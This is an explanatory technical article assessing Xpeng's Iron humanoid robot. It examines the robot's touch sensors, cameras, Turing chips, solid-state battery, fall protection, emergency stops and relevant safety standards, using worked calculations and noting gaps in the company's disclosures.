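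Touch should matter more when the task is hard to see. *ForceVLA* (Yu et al., 2025) tested a robot on five tasks that involve sustained contact, including inserting a plug, wiping a board and peeling a cucumber. It measured force at the robot's wrist rather than with a skin. Giving the model force data and a new way to combine it with images raised average success by 23.2 percentage points, and the robot inserted the plug in up to 80% of attempts. This improvement came with a single force sensor, which is a reason not to judge a robot's touch by its number of sensing points. But a wrist sensor measures only the total force on the hand, so it cannot show which finger is losing its hold.

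Another difficulty is that touch sensors from different makers produce different kinds of output, such as images, pressure grids or a few force values, so a model trained with one sensor usually cannot use another. Researchers from Tsinghua University, Berkeley, the robotics company Sharpa and other institutions tried to solve this with a model called FTP-1, according to yukun's *新一轮触觉热，真正值得关注的不只是硬件* (2026). They divided the hand into 24 regions, each with its own slot in the model's input. For each type of sensor, a small network converts the raw signals from a region into a common format, and a shared network with 300 million parameters then processes all the regions together. The researchers trained the model on about 3,000 hours of data from 26 sources and 21 types of sensor, then adapted it to 14 tasks on five hardware set-ups.

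Three thousand hours of touch data is little compared with the video available for training vision models. Xpeng can record more with its own robots, and its stores might become a good source of it. But changing the skin could make older recordings less useful, unless Xpeng uses a common format like the one in FTP-1. Xpeng therefore has a practical reason to settle the sensor layout before mass production.

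Modern Robotics & A.I. reported in its update of 5 December 2026 that He Xiaopeng had named tactile perception as the main remaining technical challenge. The outlet did not quote him directly, so it's unclear whether he meant the sensors, the data or the software. His AI Day presentation suggests that several parts of the work are unfinished. 智东西 listed six aspects of Iron's touch that Xpeng is still developing: pressure, friction, the position of a contact, shifts in the centre of gravity, impact force and slipping. The same article said Iron could already sense pressure, friction and slipping and adjust its grip. Some version of these abilities probably works today in a limited set of cases. The egg and crisp examples don't confirm this, because an engineer could program a gentle grip for a familiar object without touch sensing.

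### Touch and contact with people

A robot working as a showroom guide will touch people more often than it handles fragile objects such as eggs. Visitors may shake its hand, bump into its arm or grab it, and it can hurt them by pressing too hard or closing a joint on a finger. The experiments with bottles and plugs don't measure these risks. TACTIC, one of the research projects yukun described, extends touch from the hand to the whole arm, which is closer to what a showroom guide needs.

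Iron can detect a push on its arm with sensors in its joints and in its skin. The joint sensors register very small torques, but torque alone is not enough to locate the contact. A push of 0.1 newtons at 30 cm from the elbow produces the same torque at the elbow as a push of 0.3 newtons at 10 cm. The skin sensors can show where the contact is, and the software can then choose which way to move. A light touch that falls between two skin sensors 3 or 4 cm apart may still register at the joint.

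Xpeng claims precise control of contact force and "millisecond-level" protection against pinching, 凤凰网科技 reported. "Millisecond-level" could mean anything from one millisecond to several hundred. A robot finger closing at half a metre per second travels 5 mm in 10 milliseconds but 10 cm in 200 milliseconds, which would be far too late to prevent pinching. The reaction time also has to include both detecting the contact and stopping the motor. Xpeng has not published this time or the maximum force on a trapped finger, and both figures would be more useful to a shop owner than the number of sensing points.

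### Cameras and three-dimensional sight

Iron has four cameras, one ultrasonic sensor and nine microphones, according to 智东西. The article mentions a rear-facing camera and a stereo camera that finds the edges of steps. It also reports that Iron uses a head camera to line itself up with its charger. If the stereo camera counts as two cameras and the rear one as a third, Xpeng has not said where the fourth points. The article lists no lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

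A stereo camera measures depth much as two eyes do. It takes two pictures from slightly different positions, and a near object shifts more between them than a distant one. Software matches the same point in both pictures and calculates its distance as Z = f·B/s, where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the lenses and s is the shift in pixels.

If the focal length is 600 pixels and the lenses are 6 cm apart, the edge of a step 1.5 m away shifts by 24 pixels between the two images, and an error of one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 6 cm. At 3 m the shift is 12 pixels, and the same error changes the distance by about 25 cm. Good software can match points to a fraction of a pixel, but the error still grows with the square of the distance. The greater accuracy at short range suits a walking robot, which needs its best measurements one or two steps ahead.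 Plain surfaces, such as the white walls and polished floors common in car showrooms, are harder to measure because they give the software few points to match.

On stairs, Iron's stereo camera measures the edge and height of each step. A world model, a neural network that predicts how a scene will develop, helps predict the ground and choose where to put the foot. Xpeng has not published the camera's resolution, its range or how often the robot misjudges a step.

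### "720-degree" perception

凤凰网科技, 智东西 and Gasgoo reported that Iron has 720-degree panoramic perception. *XPeng's IRON Humanoid Is Heading to the Factory Floor* (Faisal, 2026) gives 360 degrees. A full circle is 360 degrees, so the 720-degree figure cannot be a horizontal field of view.

Xpeng has not defined "720 degrees", but the number most likely comes from panoramic photography, where Chinese companies often use it for a picture that covers every direction, including above and below. They add 360 degrees horizontally to 360 vertically, although 180 vertically is enough to cover the whole sphere. If Xpeng is using the term this way, 720 degrees includes the ceiling and the floor, while 360 covers only a circle around the robot. But Faisal may simply have corrected a number that looked impossible.

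Four cameras could cover a full circle if each saw at least 90 degrees and pointed in its own direction. With two facing the same way for stereo, only three directions remain, and each would need at least 120 degrees. Wide-angle lenses can do that, and two very wide lenses back to back can capture almost a whole sphere. But wider lenses spread the same number of pixels over a larger scene, so distant objects appear in less detail. The robot's body also blocks a head camera's view of the floor right behind the heels, where a small child might stand. The arms block part of the view whenever they move.

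Iron can also turn its head, so a company could include everything the cameras see after a turn in the field of view it reports. Such coverage would be less useful for safety than a view of all directions at once, because people can walk up from behind while the head faces a customer.

A rear camera and an ultrasonic sensor cover the area behind Iron. The ultrasonic sensor emits a pulse of sound too high for people to hear and times the echo. Sound travels about 343 metres per second, so an echo from an object one metre away returns after about 6 milliseconds. The sensor works in the dark and can detect glass, which cameras often miss. It gives only a rough direction, and soft clothing reflects sound weakly, so it works best as a backup to the camera. Xpeng has disclosed only one ultrasonic sensor, so the other sides depend on cameras for early warning and on touch after contact.

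Iron's nine microphones help it locate a person speaking up to about 5 m away. Sound from one side reaches the nearer microphone first, and software can calculate the direction from the delay, which is at most 0.44 milliseconds for two microphones 15 cm apart. In a crowded showroom, this lets the robot turn to the visitor who is speaking and then use its cameras to recognize them if they have been there before.

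The AI Day demonstration tested only a small part of this equipment. 凤凰网科技 reported that He Xiaopeng asked Iron what colour his clothes were and that the robot answered correctly. Naming a colour takes one ordinary camera and a model that can describe pictures. Having someone approach quietly from behind would better test the surround view, and a glass door would test the distance sensing.

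## Xpeng's figures for the onboard chips

Signals from Iron's cameras, microphones and touch sensors go to three Turing AI chips inside the robot. Xpeng rates them at 2,250 TOPS in total, or 750 each. TOPS means trillions of operations per second, where an operation is one addition or multiplication of two small numbers. The 2025 version of Iron had the same total, according to Electrek's *Xpeng AI Day* (2025). Xpeng rated the first Iron at 3,000 TOPS in the April 2025 release that AAP carried. That would be four chips at today's rating, but the company did not say how many the robot had.

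### Origin in Xpeng's cars

Xpeng settled the chip's core design in 2022, after scrapping earlier versions, according to KrASIA's *Is Xpeng’s G7 the new benchmark for assisted driving*. SMM's *XPENG completes tape-out of self-developed TURING chip* reported that Xpeng finished the full design on 23 August 2024 and presented it as a chip for robots, cars and flying vehicles. DIGITIMES's *XPeng's Turing chip expands beyond cars* (2026) instead describes it as a driving chip that Xpeng later extended to robots. The chip's history so far fits the DIGITIMES description better, because it first appeared in a car, the G7, in June 2025, and Iron is not yet in mass production.

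Xpeng's cars use the same chip as Iron, which makes it cheaper for the robot. 凤凰网科技 reported that Xpeng had shipped more than 200,000 chips by March 2026 and aimed to ship nearly a million that year. Even 30,000 Irons would need only 90,000 chips, so most of the design cost falls on the cars. Brian Gu said in an interview that Xpeng has now moved its current cars from Nvidia chips to its own, and that Volkswagen uses Xpeng's chips in cars for China (TechNode, *Xpeng plans to sell Turing chips to rival automakers and robotics companies*, 2026). Xpeng also plans to sell the chips to other robot makers, so a competitor's robot could have the same processor as Iron.

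### Cores, memory and number format

Some of the public detail about the chip comes from *Xpeng Turing Central ADAS SoC*, a teardown by the market research firm Yole Group of the version in Xpeng's G7 car. *The Computing Power Race of NIO, XPeng, and Li Auto* (2025), an article on the specialist blog ChinaEVHome, gives the car version's memory size. Iron could have a different amount, since Xpeng has not given a figure for the robot.

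| Feature of one Turing chip | What is public |
|---|---|
| Rated speed | 750 TOPS |
| Processor cores | 40 |
| Specialised units | two for neural networks, two for camera images |
| Manufacturing process | TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to Yole Group |
| Memory | 64 GB in cars, according to ChinaEVHome |
| Memory bandwidth | not published |
| Number format behind the TOPS figure | not published |
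| Largest model | 30 billion parameters |
| Power draw | not published |

The neural-network units do most of the arithmetic for an AI model. The image units first clean up the camera pictures, which helps with dim or backlit scenes, such as a visitor in front of a showroom window.

A chip's TOPS figure depends on the number format, because chips can multiply shorter numbers faster. Makers usually quote TOPS for 8-bit numbers. A chip that also handles 4-bit numbers may do twice as many operations per second with them, but with some loss of accuracy.

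ChinaEVHome describes Xpeng's total as "sparse" computing power. A chip that exploits sparsity skips multiplications by zero, and makers commonly double its rating, assuming that half the numbers in a model are zeros. If Xpeng doubled its figure this way, Iron's chips would reach about 1,125 TOPS on a model without those zeros.

### How the three chips divide the work

Xpeng has explained how its cars divide work among their chips. In the G7, two chips run the driving model and the third runs the model that processes speech and images in the cabin, KrASIA reported. CleanTechnica's *XPENG Drives Physical AI To Next Level* (2026) describes a similar split in newer cars, with one chip for driving, another to extend the driving abilities and a third for voice. Xpeng's driverless taxis have a fourth chip as a backup.

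Xpeng says only that Iron's three chips support the large model and whole-body motion control on the robot, according to a TechWeb article on the Chinese portal Sina. Electrek listed three AI models in the 2025 version, called VLT, VLA and VLM. Xpeng has not confirmed that each model has its own chip.

Separating some of the work can keep a language model from delaying balance corrections. A network that controls balance is usually small but has to run very often, while a language model is large and can run more slowly. A balance network with 10 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, would need only 5 GB of data per second if it ran 500 times a second at one byte per parameter. That is little for a chip like this, but if the language model is using the memory when the balance network needs it, a correction could reach the ankle a few hundredths of a second late. Engineers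 can prevent this by giving balance priority on a shared chip or by moving the language model to another one.

The three chips also can't simply work as one 2,250-TOPS chip. ChinaEVHome explains that chips in a car exchange data over links that are slower than each chip's own memory. The carmaker Nio therefore gave separate jobs to the four Nvidia chips in its earlier cars. A model running on one of Iron's chips has at most 750 TOPS available, even if the other two are idle.

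It is unclear whether one chip can take over when another fails. The second chip would need a connection to the same sensors and motors, a quick way to detect the failure and a copy of the model already in its memory. Loading a 7 GB model from storage at 3 GB per second would take more than two seconds, and a robot can fall mid-step in about one second. A backup for balance would be the most useful, since a robot that loses its language model can still stand and wait for help. The fourth chip in Xpeng's taxis suggests that the company sees a need for spare computing power where a failure is dangerous, but Xpeng has not disclosed an equivalent for Iron.

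### Why TOPS does not give a model's speed

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip multiplies a number by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, so it does about two operations per parameter. A model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 billion operations per token. At Iron's full rated speed, that would allow

2,250 × 10¹² ÷ (14 × 10⁹) ≈ 160,000 tokens per second,

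roughly a long novel every second.

Iron can't come close to this, because a chip has to fetch the parameters before it can multiply by them. At one byte each, 7 billion parameters take up 7 GB, which is far too much to keep inside the processing units, so the chip reads them all from memory again for every token. Memory bandwidth, the speed of that reading, sets a much lower limit.

Xpeng has not published the chips' memory bandwidth. ChinaEVHome repeats a rumour that each chip has a 256-bit connection to memory that makes 8,533 million transfers a second. This would give 273 GB per second, and the calculations below assume that figure. One chip could then read the 7 GB model 39 times a second (273 ÷ 7), producing one token per read.

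Reading the parameters takes about 26 milliseconds per token and the arithmetic only 0.02 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99.9% of the time. Doubling the bandwidth would nearly double the speed, while doubling the TOPS would barely change it. If each of the three chips held a third of the model and they worked together perfectly, Iron could reach about 117 tokens per second, but the slow links between chips would reduce that.

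| Model on one chip | Data read per token | Limit from arithmetic (tokens per second) | Limit from memory (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, one byte each | 7 GB | 54,000 | 39 |
| 7 billion parameters, half a byte each | 3.5 GB | at least 54,000 | 78 |
| 30 billion parameters, one byte each | 30 GB | 12,500 | 9 |
| 30 billion parameters, half a byte each | 15 GB | at least 12,500 | 18 |

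Xpeng's one published speed for a language model is in the same range as the memory limits. Liu Xianming, who heads the company's General Intelligence Center, said in August 2026 that a complete general-purpose language model ran on one Turing chip at more than 20 tokens per second, according to 东方财富网's *小鹏在单颗图灵芯片上运行完整通用大模型 推理速度超20Tokens/秒* (2026). The report does not give the model's size. At the assumed bandwidth, a chip producing 20 tokens per second can read at most 13.7 GB per token, which is about 14 billion parameters at one byte each or 27 billion at half a byte. The model could be larger if it uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many recent ones do.

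Twenty tokens are about 15 English words, and people speak two or three words a second, so 20 tokens a second is fast enough for a conversation. If the model reasons before it answers, however, a visitor would wait ten seconds for 200 tokens of reasoning.

The claim that one chip supports 30 billion parameters is probably about memory capacity. At two bytes each, 30 billion parameters take up 60 of the 64 GB. A model of that size could run, but the chip would have to read 60 GB for each token, which would limit it to fewer than five tokens per second.

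TOPS matters more for processing images than for generating speech, because a chip can process many input tokens together and read the parameters only once. If software turns each picture from Iron's four cameras into 500 tokens, processing all 2,000 with the 7-billion-parameter model takes 28 trillion operations, or 37 milliseconds at 750 TOPS. Reading the parameters takes 26 milliseconds, so the arithmetic limits the speed in this case.

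In 2025, He Xiaopeng argued for faster chips in cars, telling reporters that weaker chips may handle three to ten camera frames a second and more advanced ones up to 30, KrASIA reported. The same reasoning applies to robots. A robot walking at one metre per second moves 33 cm between frames at three frames a second and about 3 cm at 30.

### What "effective computing power" could mean

Xpeng calls the 2,250 TOPS "effective" computing power, a phrase that both Gasgoo and Lyu repeated. The phrase most likely means peak speed, because 2,250 is exactly three times one chip's rated 750 TOPS. Engineers would normally take it to mean the speed a real program reaches after the chip has lost time waiting for data, which would be lower. In a release about its driving models, XPENG (2026) also gave its driverless taxi an "effective onboard computing power" of 3,000 TOPS, exactly four times 750, even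 though the fourth chip is a backup.

Xpeng has claimed that customised design lets its software use 100% of the chip's computing power, 凤凰网科技 reported. traeai's *CVPR 2026*, an automated summary of a Chinese news report, gives a lower figure of 82.5% for Xpeng's driving model, which would be about 1,860 TOPS across three chips. In an earlier KrASIA article, company executives claimed 20% better utilisation than most car chips, but that is hard to interpret without figures for the other chips.

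He Xiaopeng said in 2025 that better compilers, which translate a model into instructions for a chip, might eventually allow one chip to replace three. This also seems hard to reconcile with the 100% claim, because software that already used every chip fully would have little room for such a gain unless the compiler reduced the number of operations.

A fair test would use a model of known size and number format and count how often it runs per second. The share of the computing power in use is

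U = (operations per run × runs per second) ÷ rated speed.

If the model in the camera example ran ten times a second, it would use 280 TOPS, or 37% of one chip. The same model writing text at 39 tokens per second would use less than 0.1%. A single usage percentage for the chip therefore means little unless Xpeng also names the task.

The delay between a camera picture and the matching motor command would be more useful to a buyer than the chip figures. A test of this delay should include the slowest responses as well as the average, and should run after Iron has walked and talked for an hour, because chips often slow down when they get hot. traeai gives a delay of 80 milliseconds for Xpeng's cars, but Xpeng has not published one for Iron.

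### Computing on the robot or in the cloud

TechWeb reported that Xpeng chose its "strong edge, weak cloud" design for response speed, privacy and running cost. The approach comes partly from Xpeng's cars. CleanTechnica wrote that the company needed local operation to meet the driving regulations it expected.

Distance causes only a small part of the delay in using remote servers. A signal in an optical fibre covers 1,000 km in about 5 milliseconds. Wireless connections and busy servers add more delay, which varies from moment to moment. A visitor might not notice an extra fifth of a second before an answer, but that is too long for a correction to the robot's balance. Crowds also slow down wireless networks, and a robot guide is busiest when the showroom is full. Gasgoo reported that Iron can map a new place after walking through it once and then find its way offline.

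Sending everything to servers would also mean uploading about 58 GB per robot in an eight-hour day, assuming each of the four cameras produced compressed video at 4 megabits per second. Much of that would be pictures of customers. With onboard processing, the pictures can stay on the robot, and Xpeng has added a dedicated security key to protect the information there.

But Xpeng calls mass production a key step towards a "data flywheel", in which recordings from robots at work improve the next model, according to TechWeb. Those recordings have to leave the robot, so how well Iron protects privacy will depend on which ones Xpeng collects and whether shops and visitors can refuse, neither of which the company has explained.

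Xpeng does not give the power draw of the three onboard chips. If they used 150 watts together, an hour of work would drain about half a kilogram of battery at the energy density Xpeng claims. All of that power would turn into heat inside the robot's padded body. In a car, the same chips have a far larger battery and more room for cooling.

Model size is a harder limit. According to Lei Tech, a Chinese technology outlet, Liu Xianming acknowledged in August that onboard computing power is inherently limited, while a model's ability to handle new situations is closely tied to its number of parameters. If Iron has as much memory per chip as the cars, its three chips have 192 GB in total. A model with 500 billion parameters would need 250 GB even at half a byte per parameter. A data centre can run such a model efficiently because each reading of the parameters serves many users, whereas a robot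 usually has one conversation at a time.

Xpeng partly addresses the problem with distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a large one. It used distillation to make a version of its driving model for cars with a single Turing chip. A distilled model can keep much of the larger one's skill at familiar tasks, which suits a robot guide that answers similar questions every day. The distilled model will probably do worse on unusual requests.

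The models also keep growing after a robot's chips are installed. Lei Tech reported that Xpeng's latest driving model has 3.5 times as many parameters as the one before. According to KrASIA, the chip team had to anticipate eight years of technical trends to give the product a five-year margin. Counting from 2022, when Xpeng settled the design, those eight years end in 2030, only three years after the first Irons go on sale.

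### What still needs a connection

Xpeng trains its models on its own servers and will send updates to the robots over the air. 凤凰网科技 reported that these will cover hardware as well as software. The hardware updates are presumably to the built-in software that controls components such as chips and motors, since a download can't change the components themselves. Customers will also need a connection to download new abilities from Xpeng's Skills Store and Model Store. Iron can take task lists through an app and report faults, which requires a network, though a local one in the shop might be enough. Xpeng has not listed which functions stop working without an internet connection.

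The plan to charge by the token is a little puzzling because Iron does most of its computing onboard. Charging this way makes sense when a company runs a model on its own servers and pays for every token. When Iron runs the model, the customer has already bought the chips and pays for the electricity. At 20 tokens per second, one chip could produce 576,000 tokens in an eight-hour day at no extra computing cost to Xpeng.

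Xpeng may intend the subscription as a licence fee for Iron's onboard models, just as some carmakers charge for features already built into the car. Or the subscription may pay for a larger model on a server, to which Iron would pass difficult questions. The second arrangement would combine quick local control with better answers, but send parts of some conversations off the robot. Xpeng plans to announce prices at the launch in 2027. By then, a shop owner would also need to know how much Iron can still do if the subscription lapses.

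## Xpeng's figures for the battery and safety equipment

Iron's motors, chips and hand heaters run on a solid-state battery. Xpeng claims that the battery stores more than 300 watt-hours per kilogram (Wh/kg) and that 20 minutes of charging gives 1.5 hours of work. Xpeng vice president Gu Jie announced on 28 October 2026 that the company had completed small-scale production of the battery, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Starts Small-Scale Production of Solid-State Battery for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

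### Solid and liquid electrolytes

In an ordinary lithium battery, lithium ions move between two electrodes through a flammable liquid called the electrolyte, while a thin plastic film keeps the electrodes apart. If a nail or a hard blow tears the film, the electrodes touch and a large current heats the spot. Past a certain temperature, reactions inside the cell produce heat faster than it can escape, and the liquid can catch fire. This process, called thermal runaway, can spread from one cell to the next.

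In an all-solid-state battery, a solid layer carries the ions and separates the electrodes, as RFID世界网's *小鹏首发机器人专用固态电池* (2026) explains. A fire is less likely without the liquid electrolyte used in conventional lithium-ion batteries. It is still possible, because the electrodes hold just as much energy and needles of lithium can grow through some solid layers and short-circuit the cell.

Makers also use "solid-state", without the "all", for cells that combine a solid electrolyte with some liquid or gel, which fills the gaps between the solid surfaces and helps ions cross. These cells are easier to manufacture than all-solid-state ones, but some of the fire risk remains.

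In November 2025, XPENG called Iron's battery "all-solid-state". A year later, 凤凰网科技 and Gasgoo both wrote only "solid-state" in their AI Day reports. Yicai's *小鹏机器人固态电池小批量量产* (2026) used "solid-state" for the battery now in production and "all-solid-state" for the 2025 promise. RFID世界网 still wrote "all-solid-state", but its article is a repost from an unnamed source. The production battery more likely contains some liquid or gel, because an all-solid-state battery would be a rare achievement that Xpeng would have every reason to advertise, though "solid-state" could also be shorthand. A laboratory could check by opening a cell, heating it in a vacuum and weighing what evaporates.

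Gu Jie said that the battery withstands impact and nail-penetration tests. In a nail test, engineers drive a steel nail through a charged cell to short-circuit it, and RFID世界网 reported that Xpeng's battery did not catch fire. Gasgoo wrote that the design prevents thermal runaway. The car blogger 驾座上的老麦 (2026), writing in Chinese, made the weaker claim that the design stops thermal runaway from spreading. In that case, one cell could still fail, but the failure would not spread to its neighbours. The weaker claim is easier to believe, and a design that met it would keep most faults small.

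Fire is a greater concern in Iron than the size of its battery suggests, because the battery sits inside a padded body that visitors stand next to and touch. In a car, a metal floor separates the battery from the passengers, who can get out. Iron may also fall on its battery many times, and a single nail test does not show what repeated falls do to a cell.

### Energy per kilogram

In October, Gu Jie described the battery as about 30% lighter than a conventional one, with roughly 30% more capacity. In November, Xpeng claimed 30% more energy at the same weight. If both October figures apply at once, the battery stores about 1.86 times (1.3 ÷ 0.7) as much energy per kilogram as a conventional one, compared with 1.3 times under the November claim.

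| Reading of the claim | Energy per kilogram compared with a conventional battery | Conventional battery this implies, if Iron's stores 300 Wh/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 30% more energy at the same weight | 1.3 times | 231 Wh/kg |
| 30% less weight for the same energy | 1.43 times | 210 Wh/kg |
| 30% less weight and 30% more energy at once | 1.86 times | 162 Wh/kg |

The November wording is safer to use because it is more recent and less ambiguous. It also suggests that 300 Wh/kg describes the cells alone, although Modern Robotics & A.I. applied the figure to the whole pack. A good liquid-electrolyte cell stores around 231 Wh/kg. A complete pack usually stores less energy per kilogram than its cells because it also includes a casing, wiring and electronics. If those parts added 20% to the weight of Iron's cells, the pack would store 250 Wh/kg.

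### Running time and charging

With 20 minutes of charging after every 90 minutes of work, Iron can work about 82% of the time. That is 19.6 hours a day, or slightly less counting the walk to and from the charger. A single Iron would leave its post about 13 times a day, although Xpeng advertises round-the-clock service. A team could cover the gaps by taking turns, with 11 robots keeping nine at work. In an eight-hour shift that starts with a full battery, one robot would work for 6 hours 40 minutes and charge four times.

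The battery has to take in 90 minutes' worth of energy in 20 minutes, so the charging power must be 4.5 times the robot's average use. Xpeng has disclosed neither figure. The following example assumes an average draw of 500 watts:

- Energy for 1.5 hours: 500 W × 1.5 h = 750 Wh
- Battery weight at 300 Wh/kg: 750 ÷ 300 = 2.5 kg
- Charging power over a third of an hour: 750 Wh ÷ ⅓ h = 2,250 W, or 2.25 kW

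These figures leave out energy lost during charging. If a tenth were lost, the charger would draw 2.5 kW, or about 11 amps at China's 220 volts. An ordinary Chinese wall socket supplies up to 10 amps, so a shop might need the heavier-duty socket used for air conditioners.

In the same example, a conventional battery at 231 Wh/kg would need to weigh 3.25 kg to store 750 Wh. The solid-state battery would save three quarters of a kilogram, about 1% of Iron's weight. At an equal weight of 2.5 kg, the conventional battery would run the robot for 69 minutes instead of 90. The extra 21 minutes are useful, but lower fire risk may be the better reason to pay for a solid-state battery.

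Heat could limit how often Iron charges this fast. If 5% of the charging energy turned into heat inside the battery, the battery would generate about 110 watts of heat for 20 minutes, enough to warm 2.5 kg of cells by roughly 50°C if none escaped. The battery therefore needs good cooling, and the padding around it makes that harder.

Frequent charging also wears a battery out. Thirteen charges a day come to nearly 4,800 a year, and many lithium batteries lose about a fifth of their capacity within 1,000 to 2,000 full charges. Iron's battery could lose that much in under six months of continuous work, or in a year or two of single shifts. It would wear more slowly if it were larger and Iron charged only part of it each time. This is possible, since Xpeng never describes 1.5 hours as the running time on a full charge. A buyer would need to know how many charges the battery lasts and what a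 replacement costs.

### Why a robot falls when the power goes off

A factory arm is bolted to the floor, so when its power goes off, brakes can clamp its joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot has no such safe position while standing. Motors hold its knees against the weight of the body, and small corrections at the ankles and hips keep its centre of mass above its feet. Without power, the knees give way. Brakes could lock them, but the robot would then be easy to tip over, and in the middle of a step it would have only one foot on the floor.

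When a rigid body as tall as Iron topples, a lean of 2 degrees grows to 20 degrees in about a second. The top of a uniform rod 1.7 m long hits the floor at √(3gL), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and L is the rod's length, or about 7 metres per second (roughly 25 km/h).

智东西 gave the most detailed description of Iron's defences against falls. When someone pushes Iron, it adjusts its posture and can brace itself with its hands. If it cannot avoid falling, it bends its knees and cushions the impact. Xpeng claims this reduces the impact energy by about 40%.

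A 40% reduction still leaves a hard blow. A 62 kg robot whose centre of mass drops 80 cm releases about 490 joules. Removing 40% leaves roughly 290, as much as a 10 kg sack dropped from 3 m. Because energy depends on the square of speed, a head that would have hit the floor at 25 km/h would still hit it at about 20. The system probably protects the robot better than it protects a small child standing beside it, and Xpeng does not claim that Iron steers its fall away from people.

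After a fall, Iron checks itself for damage. If it finds no serious fault, it gets up and continues working. Otherwise, it cuts its own power, which is safe because it is already on the floor, and calls an administrator. The check prevents Iron from standing up on a damaged knee and falling again, but it can only find faults that the robot's sensors can detect. A crack in a metal part might go unnoticed until the part breaks.

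### Stop controls

Staff can stop Iron with an app, physical buttons or a remote control, Gasgoo reported, and 凤凰网科技 described the three methods as independent. The buttons work without a wireless connection, but staff have to come within reach of a robot that may be moving its arms. The remote works from a few metres away. The app is the slowest, since staff have to find and unlock a phone, but it could be useful for stopping a robot in another room.

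The three stop methods are independent only if their signals also take separate paths inside the robot. If all three went through the same program, a crash of that program would disable them all.

Xpeng has not explained what the robot does when someone presses stop. It could freeze on its feet, kneel down and switch off, or lose power at once. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, has a category for each:

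| Stop category | What happens | Effect on a standing two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power goes off immediately | It collapses |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | It can kneel or sit first |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | It stands still and keeps balancing |

The standard accepts only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, because a machine that still has power can start moving again. Category 1 suits Iron best in most cases, but kneeling takes a second or more, and during that time the robot still depends on the motors and software that may have caused the emergency. If an arm is crushing someone's hand, stopping the arm at once while the legs keep balancing would be better than kneeling or collapsing.

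A related standard, ISO 13850, requires an emergency stop control to be red on a yellow background and to stay engaged until someone resets it. A button on a phone screen does not qualify, so the app can only supplement the physical controls.

### Collisions, cables and personal data

Xpeng's other safety equipment covers a mixture of mechanical, electrical and privacy problems.

| Equipment | Failure it addresses |
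|---|---|
| Two communication lines | A broken cable or loose plug cuts off part of the body |
| Rear camera and ultrasonic sensor | The robot steps or turns into someone behind it |
| Automatic emergency braking | A person walks into the robot's path |
| Grip control in a collision | A bump makes the robot drop what it is carrying |
| Security key on the robot | Someone copies personal data from its memory |

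Cables in a robot bend every time a joint moves, so a spare line makes sense. If each line had a one in a thousand chance of failing in a given month, and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing in the same month would be one in a million. But failures are not independent when two cables run through the same elbow, because one crushing blow could cut both. A second line also doesn't help if the battery or a motor fails.

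Xpeng took the idea of automatic emergency braking from cars. 凤凰网科技 reported that Iron can stop within one second at best. If it slowed evenly over one second from a walking speed of 1 metre per second, it would travel half a metre. But a walking robot can't stop just by halting its legs, because it would topple forward. In a simple model of walking, the robot must place its foot v·√(h/g) ahead of its centre of mass to come to rest, where v is its speed, h is the height of its centre of mass and g is gravitational acceleration. At 1 metre per second and a height of 95 cm, this distance is 31 cm. Iron may therefore have to step towards the person it is trying to avoid, so it has to detect people early.

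If the robot keeps its grip during a collision, it avoids dropping a bottle or spilling a drink. Holding on could be dangerous if it is shaking a visitor's hand, so in that case it should let go. The software must tell a hand from a bottle, partly through the touch sensors, and must prioritize releasing a trapped finger over keeping a secure grip.

A security key like Iron's normally encrypts the robot's memory, so a thief who removed the storage could not read its information about visitors. The key may also verify that commands and updates come from Xpeng or the owner, which would help prevent an intruder from taking control of the robot and hurting someone. In 2025, Xpeng announced the rule "Privacy data does not leave the robot", but encryption cannot stop a company that holds the key or writes the software from breaking that rule.

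### International safety standards

In its September 2026 release, XPENG wrote that Iron "meets high safety standards", without naming any. The closest fit for a robot guide is ISO 13482, a 2014 standard for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots. It requires the maker to identify hazards, such as instability, battery faults and harmful contact with people, and to estimate the risk of each. The maker must reduce the risks first through the design, then through protective equipment, and only then through warnings, and must verify that the measures work.

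Safety functions such as an emergency stop must also be reliable enough for the risk. Another standard, ISO 13849-1, grades this reliability from a to e. Level d, a common requirement for robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Even at that level, 10,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year could together have up to 20 such failures annually. Meeting this requirement with a large neural network would be difficult because engineers cannot list all its possible errors. Makers therefore usually put safety functions in a small separate controller that can override the AI. Xpeng has not said whether Iron has such a controller.

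ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and would matter if Iron moved into factories, but it was written mainly for arms on a stable base. ISO has been developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to balance, which was still a draft in 2025. It also concerns industrial robots, so it would not cover Iron working as a showroom guide. These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them, but a shop owner could reasonably ask for a certificate that names the standard, the robot version and the laboratory.

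### Splashes and rain

Iron is splash-proof but, as He Xiaopeng admitted, not rain-proof. Xpeng has not published a rating on the international scale for water protection, the IP code. On that scale, protection against splashes from every direction (IPX4) is stricter than protection against falling spray (IPX3), so a robot with an official splash rating should survive a rain shower. Xpeng probably means only that Iron can withstand something like a spilled drink that staff wipe off quickly. Rain lasts longer and can seep into seams in the skin, the air ducts in the hands and the charging contacts.

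Wet weather can also be a problem indoors, because visitors bring water in on their shoes. Iron wears rubber-soled shoes with a ripple pattern. 智东西 reported that it can walk on carpet, tiles and fairly smooth floors, but did not list wet tiles, where the robot could slip and need its fall protection.

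## The idea of developing brain and body together

He Xiaopeng argued at AI Day that a robot's brain and body must evolve together, according to Le Fil Robotique's *À l'AI Day 2026 de XPeng, He Xiaopeng affirme que le cerveau* (2026), an automated French digest of a Pandaily report. "Evolve" here means that engineers revise both from one version to the next. In a release carried by 东方财富网, Xpeng also predicts that the next breakthrough in physical AI will come from this approach, and that what a machine can do will be limited by how far models, control and hardware advance together.

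Xpeng designs Iron's AI models, control software, chips and body itself. If the robot's fingers keep slipping, Xpeng can retrain the model, adjust the grip control or change the fingertip. A company that buys robot hands from a supplier may have only the first two options. He Xiaopeng expects in-house work on a single piece of hardware or software to lose value in robotics unless a company also connects the pieces. Gasgoo's *He Xiaopeng takes direct charge as XPENG robot accelerates toward mass production* (2026) reported that he took direct charge of the robot unit in June 2026. This should make it easier to settle disputes between the teams.

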